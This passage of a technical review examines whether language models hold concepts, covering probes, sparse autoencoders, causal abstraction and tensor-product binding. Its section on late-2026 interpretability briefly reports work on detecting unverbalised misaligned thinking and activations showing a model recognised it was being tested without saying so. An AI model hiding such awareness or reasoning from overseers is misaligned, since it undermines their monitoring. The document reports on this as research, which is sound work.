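Coelho Mollo and Millière try to fill this gap by looking at how the model's internal states arose, using a theory of representation from the philosophy of biology. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts survived by doing so. Likewise, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carries that information. A state can also fail to perform this function, which is how the theory explains error.

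Text gives a model the information indirectly, just as most people learn about enriched uranium only from others. For the history, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges rank pairs of answers purely by how true they are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the higher-ranked answers. Internal states then persist because they help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model that invents facts can still have such states, because they can misrepresent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as in networks that learn a board game from records of moves.

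If a network's random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained chatbot, the two would give the same answers, but on this theory only the trained one would refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this odd consequence. Others take it as a reason to doubt that history matters so much, because no test could tell the two networks apart. Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that a fairly marginal stage of training is unlikely to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a model performs and whether its states refer are separate questions.

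Recent critics have adapted the case against language models to cover training on feedback. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the theory of representation for the sake of argument but disputes the account of the models' training history. It argues that text prediction produces states that represent which words occur together, and that feedback then redirects those states towards what people believe. Because judges can reward only what they take to be true, training favours a model that repeats a mistake they all share. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly notes that such models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can distort those truths.

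This is a serious problem for the example with the judges, but much less of one when no judge is involved, as when a model writes a program that either passes its tests or fails. In 2020, Bender and Koller granted that tests included with Java code would give a suitable learner partial access to what the code means. They also listed computer file systems among the things that speakers' intents can be about. So by their definition, a model trained by acting in software could learn what "file" means, though this training would not help it learn what "coconut" means.

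A reader of a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that engineers also tune an industrial controller until its internal states guide successful behaviour. In both cases, a person decides what counts as success. The comparison shows how little the theory requires, but its defenders claim only that some states refer. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the models understand anything.

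Training on images as well as text only partly answers this case. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained on text alone or alongside unrelated photographs, and they don't deny that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text. Critics who want to extend the argument to paired photographs can use Searle's reply that signals from a robot's camera are only more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree. They doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, refers to anything beyond the pictures and captions, because the matching task doesn't require it to track anything more. Attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing either, unless training changes the model based on the results of the robot's actions. Some newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, do train perception, language and action together.

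### Disagreements about facts and about words

Experiments could settle several of these points. Bender and Koller's claim about information would be weakened if a model trained only on text could be shown labels for a few objects and then match other words to other objects. Conceptual role theory would be much less convincing if such a model needed as many labels as a model with no training on text. To test whether feedback ties a model's states to the world or to people's beliefs, researchers could use questions on which the people giving feedback share a mistake and the model has evidence of the truth. If the model's states still matched the mistaken belief, that would support the critics. And a model that kept misusing a word after experts corrected it would be a poor candidate for inheriting reference from a community.

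Other disagreements would remain whatever the results were. Bender and Koller acknowledge that accurate translation by a system trained separately on text in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. People who define meaning as a link to a speaker's intent can say the same about any task a system does well, while those who define it as a role among concepts can reply that the system has most of what matters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers may have differed partly over what counts as non-trivial.

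An octopus could have a state that carries information about coconuts, affects its replies and combines freely with its other states. People who think these three conditions are enough for having a concept would say that the octopus has the concept of a coconut, while people who also require reference could agree with them on every fact about the octopus and still say that it doesn't.

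## Does a network use the concepts researchers find in it?

Interpretability research investigates what a system's internal parts stand for and how they produce its behaviour. Many of its best-known findings show that a network's activation vectors contain information about a concept, but do not show that the network's behaviour depends on that information, which the use condition requires.

### What a probe's score measures

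Researchers often look for such information with probes, like the ones that predicted GPS coordinates from the vectors for city names. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they run sentences through the model and record the vector for each word. They pair each vector with the correct label, such as noun or verb, and adjust the probe's weights until it predicts the labels well. The language model's weights don't change. Then they test the probe on new sentences.

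A high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. The vector for "walk" usually identifies the word, so a probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. It could then score well even if the network had no representation of verbs in general.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their data had 45 parts of speech, so they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45. "Walk" might get 17 wherever it appeared. The language model couldn't have learned anything about these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted each probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones, and called the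 difference selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, about grammatical links between words, a probe of this size did slightly better on random labels than on real ones. Comparing the two accuracies can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels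 was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

Control tasks have weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give a word such as "love" the same random label everywhere, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it rather different from the task it is supposed to check. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the language model scored 74.5% on random labels, making it the least selective in the comparison, although another test had ranked it as the most selective.

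Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, presents them as the baseline for probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activation vectors from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model answered directly, and trained probes to predict which vectors would lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a vector's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main comparison did better than these controls.

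Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the network's vectors contain the information. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Unlike a probe, which can find only properties that a researcher has thought of, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that breaks activation vectors into many features, few of which are active at a time. Researchers turned to it because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. As *a technical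 primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains, overlapping features would normally interfere with one another, but the network loses little if each is rarely active.

The autoencoder handles an activation vector x in two steps, and training adjusts both:

1. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present. For feature i, the strength is f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), where w_i and b_i are learned numbers. Many strengths come out as zero.
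2. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i. Here d_i is the direction for feature i and c is a fixed offset.
3. Training changes the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The directions have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

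Suppose x is [3, 4] and the offset is zero. Two features with directions [1, 0] and [0, 1] can rebuild x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with direction [0.6, 0.8] can also rebuild x exactly with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If vectors like this are common, training favours the single feature. The researcher built in this preference for a few strong features, and the network under study may not organise its computation that way.

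To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Another model then predicts from the label how active the feature will be in new passages, and the label scores well if the predictions are accurate. This tests whether the label describes when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the network's later computation.

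The post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a way to test a vector's label by using it in a prompt. Researchers froze the weights of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained the vector for one new word on examples of terse answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They thought this was a failure until they asked for a tiramisu recipe with "a lack answer" and got "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single sentence, which is how a person would have described the examples, didn't produce the same terse tone. So the label that best describes a vector's effect may look wrong to people.

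### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

In May 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on vectors from the middle of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or was a picture of the bridge. They then carried out a causal intervention, which means changing an internal state to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

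This is much better evidence of use than a label, because later layers respond to the direction in the way one would expect from the label. But the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside ordinary use. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control the model's output, but not how much the model relies on it to answer an ordinary question about San Francisco. Removing the feature at its normal strength and checking which answers get worse would test that better.

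Features also differ in how much control they give researchers over a network's behaviour. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. This fits the distinction between containing information and using it, since two features could detect bridges equally well while only one has much influence on what the network does next.

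### Doubts about the features

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but it still passes on information about the words it receives, and an autoencoder can turn that information into features that are active on particular words. A sensible label therefore can't show that the network learned the concept, for much the same reason that a high probe score can't. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

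The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small one might have a single feature where a larger one has several narrower ones. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first had found, and it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. David Chanin and colleagues found that a feature for words starting with "s" could fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" was active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one active feature adds less to the penalty than two. The network may therefore still represent the first letter of "short" when the "s" feature is inactive.

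Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features if their training starts from different random values. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) cites this instability as a reason to build models with explicit concepts instead of searching for concepts afterwards. Shani also says the field still lacks criteria to distinguish a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with that concept, and cites newer work showing that the features that recur tend to matter most to the network's function. Unstable features don't necessarily mean that the network lacks stable structure, because two autoencoders can divide the same structure into different features.

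Simpler methods have often done as well as sparse autoencoders or better. In one of them, a researcher averages the activation vectors for texts that involve a concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, this method was the best at detecting concepts, and prompting was the best at steering the model. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes that used autoencoder features. Both comparisons started with a known concept and labelled examples, which favours the simpler methods. An autoencoder may still be useful for finding concepts that researchers didn't know to look for.

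### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The two best-known teams in this field have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was replacing ambitious reverse engineering with problems where it can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, where a simple difference between activations proved useful.

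Anthropic followed on December 3, 2026, with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to decompose models fully into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to affect safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey presents the shift as a response to urgent needs and does not say that networks have no interpretable components. Anthropic also hasn't given up on sparse autoencoders, which the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still describe as a valuable tool.

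Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks the original problem was mostly a mistake. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata also withdraws a famous example from 2019, in which an image network seemed to store the concept of a car in a set of dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination, so it failed the use condition.

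If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder that adds its own assumptions. The estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports stronger evidence about use from another Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters also notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain what models do in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron's label might fit ordinary text but not those situations.

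Some newer methods put activation vectors into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe a vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the vector but doesn't directly reward accuracy, so the researchers confirmed the findings with other methods.

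Anthropic's Jacobian lens links the reading of a concept more closely to the concept's effects. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each later number would change if each earlier number changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to estimate which words a vector tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar vectors and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The improved version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. An average effect doesn't prove that a vector had that effect in any particular answer.

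### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction tests whether a short program describes what a network does, which is a more detailed claim than that the network uses some feature. Researchers write the program, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it begins by adding the first two. The program would be:

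```
s = a + b
total = s + c
```

The researcher picks a part of the network that might hold `s`, and then:

1. runs the network on 4, 6 and 9, and records the values in that part;
2. runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the values in that part with the recorded ones;
3. compares the output with the program's prediction. In the program, `s` becomes 10 and `c` is still 3, so the total should be 13.

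Other outputs would suggest other explanations:

| What the copied part holds | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The whole total | 19 |

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output agrees with the program's. Even with a high score, the network may compute the answer differently from the program. For example, it would also give 13 if the part held 4 and 6 separately and a later layer added them. To check, researchers could copy smaller pieces of the part one at a time. If one piece changes the output to 9 and another changes it to 10, the network hasn't yet added the numbers at that point.

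In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a task that psychologists have used to study abstract thought in infants and animals. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects in both pairs are related in the same way. Two matching pairs count as the same, and so do two mismatched pairs. Some researchers had argued that the task requires symbols. The obvious program for it compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

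Geiger and colleagues show how neurons could do the first comparison. One neuron computes max(0, x − y) and another computes max(0, y − x). For 5 and 5, both give 0, while for 5 and 3 they give 2 and 0. The two neurons together represent whether the objects match, though neither does so alone. Researchers found no such groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task from examples. They did find the comparison after rotating the space of activation vectors, that is, describing the same vectors along different axes. A value that the network uses might be spread over many neurons but lie along a single new axis.

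This is the strongest kind of evidence that a network uses an intermediate concept, in this case whether the two items in a pair are the same. It also supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's suggestion that a successful network might implement a symbolic procedure, at least for a small task. But the strength of the evidence depends on how much freedom researchers have in choosing the new axes.

### When any network matches any program

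Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if researchers may use any reversible mapping between activation vectors and the program's variables, because under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task then matches any program that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that can produce it.

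Under those assumptions, a mapping that can identify the exact input from the vector can also compute the program's output for that input, and then produce a vector that makes the network give the same answer. The mapping, then, performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network, just as a large probe can learn the labels by itself.

Sutter and colleagues found that this happens in practice too. They gave language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They compared the models with a program that checked the order of the names and used the result to choose one. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights matched this program in 100% of tests, though they couldn't do the task at all. The theorem assumes that the network can solve the task, so it doesn't cover these models.

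There are several ways to limit the problem:

- **Use simpler mappings.** Linear mappings, which include rotations, came close to a perfect match only after the largest model had been trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they may also do some of the work.
- **Test on new material.** When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the flexible mapping failed. It had evidently learned things about particular names.
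- **Use controls.** Researchers can try the same mapping on a random network or with arbitrary labels, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes.
- **Report the trade-off.** A match is more convincing if a simple mapping achieves it, and researchers can show how accuracy rises as the mapping becomes more complex.

Sutter and colleagues don't think any of these fully solves the problem. A rule that allows only linear mappings assumes that networks store concepts linearly, which is something researchers want to find out. The rule is still reasonable in practice, because Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a trained large language model where a variable shown to have a causal role needed a non-linear mapping. More recent work continues to restrict the mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear ones and acknowledges that several can fit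 the same network and program. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies when a learned division of a network keeps its causal meaning.

Testing on new material seems the best of these remedies, because a claim that a network uses a concept should hold for new examples too. If a network uses a variable for the order of names, the mapping that finds the variable for Juana and Kristi should also find it for new names.

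### Whether a state can be wrong

Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, is harder to test than information or use. Suppose the adding network is right except when the first two numbers are 7 and 8. The part for `s` then holds what it normally holds for 16, and the total is one too high. It is natural to say that the part misrepresents the sum, but the network also perfectly fits a different program, in which `s` is the sum of the first two numbers except that 7 and 8 give 16. According to that program, the network never makes an error.

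Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation depends on having a reason to prefer a program that fits slightly less well. Without such a reason, researchers can always redescribe an error as an odd rule. One reason is that a simpler program may predict better in new cases. Another is that the larger system might treat the wrong total as a mistake and correct it.

Others, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, base the standard on the state's function. A rock in the sun and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), it is natural to say that only the thermometer has the function of representing it, so only the thermometer can misrepresent it. Baker and colleagues add that the standard can come from the system's task or from the format that the rest of the system can use. For instance, if later layers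 can use only linear information, the mistakes of the best linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. *Representation in large language models* argues against making error a requirement, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure on their own.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) propose a stricter standard for when a language model's representation resembles belief. The model must use the representation, which must also be accurate, coherent and uniform. To be accurate, it must usually be right about things the model should know. To be coherent, it must not mark both a claim and its negation as true. To be uniform, it must work the same way across subjects, so a direction that separates true from false statements about cities but not about animals would fail this requirement.

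David Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should aim to find propositional attitudes, such as believing that a bridge is in San Francisco or wanting to mention it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows at most that the model has the bridge in mind in some sense, not what the model believes about it. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) similarly distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model has a feature that unifies the many ways a thing can appear. At the second, it keeps track of facts that connect such features, and at the third, it grasps a principle that explains those facts. Most evidence from sparse autoencoders concerns only the first level. Value swaps can test the others, for example by showing that a network adds numbers instead of looking up memorised totals.

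A concept is only one component of a belief, so a state could fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief and still be a concept. But the requirement that a state can be wrong also applies to concepts, and researchers could test it. If a picture of another red suspension bridge activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and this made the model name the wrong bridge, the feature would explain the error.

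### A variable named "tree"

A symbolic program has to meet the same standards. Suppose a robot lawnmower runs this code:

```
tree = tall_shape_ahead(camera)
if tree: turn_left()
```

McDermott's renaming test showed that naming a variable `tree` is not evidence that it represents trees. An engineer could test what information the variable carries by putting trees, lamp posts and people in front of the camera. If the variable is true for all of them, it tracks tall obstacles. The engineer could test whether the program uses the variable by setting it to true on an empty lawn and seeing whether the mower turns. In a badly maintained program, the variable might be written to a log but have no effect on the mower.

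Whether the variable is wrong about a lamp post depends on what the program uses it for. If the mower is supposed to avoid anything tall, the variable is correct and only its name is misleading. If another part of the program uses it to count trees for a garden survey, the lamp post causes an error. The program could use the same variable for both purposes, and then its name would be even less useful for deciding whether it is wrong.

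The engineer has a large advantage over someone who studies a neural network, because the program already lists its variables and nobody has to search for a mapping before changing one. But an engineer who interprets the program flexibly enough can also find variables that no programmer wrote. Geiger and colleagues describe a version of the program for comparing pairs that stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but not whether the second pair matches. That can still be worked out, because if the first pair matches and the answer is "same", the second pair must match too. To change only this implied variable, an engineer would have to replace part of the program's code instead of setting a stored value. Anyone who accepts such a complicated intervention as evidence that a neural network has a concept would have to accept it for this program too.

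## Can networks keep track of which part plays which role?

To meet the recombination condition, a system must use the same state for cats in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" and still distinguish the two thoughts. A Prolog program distinguishes them by argument position. The facts `chases(cats, dogs)` and `chases(dogs, cats)` contain the same symbols, but the interpreter compares first arguments only with first arguments, so it treats them as different facts. A vector has no obvious slot for the chaser, so a network needs some other way to record which element fills which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

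Suppose a network represents cats as (1, 2) and dogs as (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its nouns. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both get the sum (4, 3). Adding a vector for "chase" doesn't help, because it changes both sums in the same way.

The network could instead have one vector for cats as chasers and an unrelated one for cats as prey. But 10,000 nouns in 20 roles would then need 200,000 vectors, and nothing the network learned about one would carry over to another. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized Hinton's proposal for this. A better solution would combine a reusable vector for cats with one for the role.

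### Multiplying concepts by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed to combine them by multiplication. He began this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). To encode "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb for simplicity, the network multiplies each noun by its role and adds the two tables:

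```
cats × subject     dogs × object      sum
    [1  0]             [0  3]         [1  3]
    [2  0]      +      [0  1]    =    [2  1]
```

"Dogs chase cats" gives a different table, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).

A later layer can recover who is chasing by multiplying the table by the subject role. In the table for "cats chase dogs", the top row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object role gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

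With these role vectors, the table keeps the two nouns in separate columns. NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English, similarly had a separate group of input units for each of seven letters. Smolensky wanted a method that would also work when the roles were spread over all the units. Suppose the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (−1, 1). The table for "cats chase dogs" then has rows (−2, 4) and (1, 3), and every number in it depends on both nouns. Multiplying the table by the subject role gives (2, 4), which is twice the vector for cats, so halving it recovers cats exactly.

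Exact recovery is possible only if no role vector is a combination of the others. Role vectors with two numbers therefore allow only two roles without interference. A whole table can fill a role in a larger structure, as in "Ann thinks that cats chase dogs", but the tables grow quickly. If noun vectors have 100 numbers and role vectors have 50, a simple sentence needs 5,000 numbers and a sentence inside another needs 250,000.

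### Whether encoded parts can have effects

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that such a table doesn't really contain its parts. Murat Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes their definition, by which one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that the part must be physically there whenever the whole is. The symbol `cats` is there in `chases(cats, dogs)`, but (1, 2) appears nowhere in the table with rows (−2, 4) and (1, 3). Fodor and McLaughlin thought that the table at most represents a structure without having one, much as the word "square" represents a shape without being square. They also argued that if the parts aren't there, they can't cause anything, so no process can respond to them.

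Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who defended connectionism, accepted that the parts aren't literally present. He argued that the table is still compositional, though not in the classical way. David Chalmers went further and claimed to have refuted the causal argument with a working network whose operations responded to structure that was only implicit in its vectors. Aydede considered it an open empirical question whether only explicit parts can have effects. He said Fodor and McLaughlin never really argued for this, but mostly asked how else it could work.

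A small calculation supports their critics. Reversing the sign of the first column in the table with rows (−2, 4) and (1, 3) gives the table for "dogs chase cats", with rows (2, 4) and (−1, 3). The same operation swaps the roles of any two nouns, and the network never produces (1, 2) or (3, 1) separately. The result still depends on which nouns are in the table and which roles they have. So a process can respond to parts it never extracts, though swapping two nouns is much simpler than drawing an inference.

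Aydede also thought that the two sides had misunderstood what was at stake. He argued that a network has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure, however it stores the parts. A network that met these conditions would be a new kind of classical system rather than a rival to one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* similarly argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that the supposed counterexamples don't refute their conclusion.

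Neither side conceded. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. *On being systematically connectionist* reported that its authors knew of no major defender of the classical view who had admitted in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. The tensor product was hand-designed, so the debate left open what a trained network would do. In 1990 Smolensky doubted that existing learning methods could produce representations of linguistic structure. He added that if networks ever learned them, researchers would still need a theory like his to explain how they worked.

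### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues, a group that includes Smolensky, searched for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Their formula for a vector E is

E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i is the vector for an element such as a word, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The numbers W and b stretch, rotate and shift the table so that it fits the network's own vector. The researchers then:

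1. decide what counts as an element and what counts as a role;
2. run the network on many inputs and adjust f, r, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's;
3. take new inputs, put the formula's vectors in place of the network's, and let the rest of the network produce the output;
4. count a success only if the entire output is correct.

The researchers started with small networks that had learned to reverse a list of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One part of each network turns the list into a single vector, and another produces the output from that vector. They tried five kinds of role for a letter: its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its neighbours, and a single role shared by all letters, which ignores order.

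When the role combined position from the left and position from the right, the formula reproduced the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks. Position from the right alone did almost as well, and position from the left alone did poorly, as one might expect for reversal. Defining roles by neighbours gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21 but did worse than using both positions, so the formula didn't succeed just because it had many adjustable numbers. Across four network designs and three tasks, using both positions averaged over 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other.

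The scheme that ignores order failed on all these tasks, but it did reasonably well when the networks had learned to sort letters into alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. Networks may therefore record roles mainly when the task requires it.

### Sentences packed into a full stop

A language model's attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the first place where the model has the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues took the vector for the full stop from seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate network, the reader, to reconstruct the sentence from that vector.

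When the roles were subject, verb and object, the reader was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", whether it was given the models' own vectors or the formula's. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the reader to produce a grammatical analysis. The vector at the full stop apparently represents the order of the words more than their grammatical structure.

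With these varied sentences, the reader did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, its accuracy was 71% on the real vectors and 96% on the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with some noise, and that the formula reproduces the structure without the noise. That is plausible, but the reader only had to reproduce the words in order, so anything else in the vectors counted as noise. Judging the sentence's tone might have required information that the formula left out.

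### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The reader, like a probe, may pick up information that the language model itself never uses. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues put the formula's vectors back into GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and let it finish the task. They used six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3;
- syllogisms, in which the model picks the conclusion that follows from two premises;
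- predicting what a short Python program returns;
- turning a sentence into the passive;
- putting a past-tense sentence into the present;
- turning a statement into a yes/no question.

The researchers replaced the vectors in every layer for every part of the input that varied between problems. With the best choice of roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. Without the replacements, the model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks.

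The best formulas used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object" or "second letter in the list called x". In these formulas, each word's vector also contains all the earlier words. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". Formulas in which each vector held only its own word did worse, which suggests that the model combines several bound elements in one vector.

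However, the researchers wrote the program that assigned these roles. The formula used the program's labels for which adjective described the object, while GPT-OSS had to work this out from the text. The result therefore describes the vectors the model produces, but not how it computes them. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and note that transformers usually have no built-in operation for tensor products.

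A good fit also doesn't identify the exact roles. A formula that counts positions from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the count from the right could be ignored. Other vector schemes for binding are special cases of the same formula, so the method can't distinguish between them either. This problem is less serious than the one Sutter and colleagues found with flexible mappings, because this formula can represent only a narrow range of structures and doesn't fit when the roles are wrong.

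### Editing one part of a structure

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to change one part of a vector without disturbing the rest. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists," McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as though it had read the second sentence.

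The model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. Changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0% of cases, moving a relative clause in 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%.

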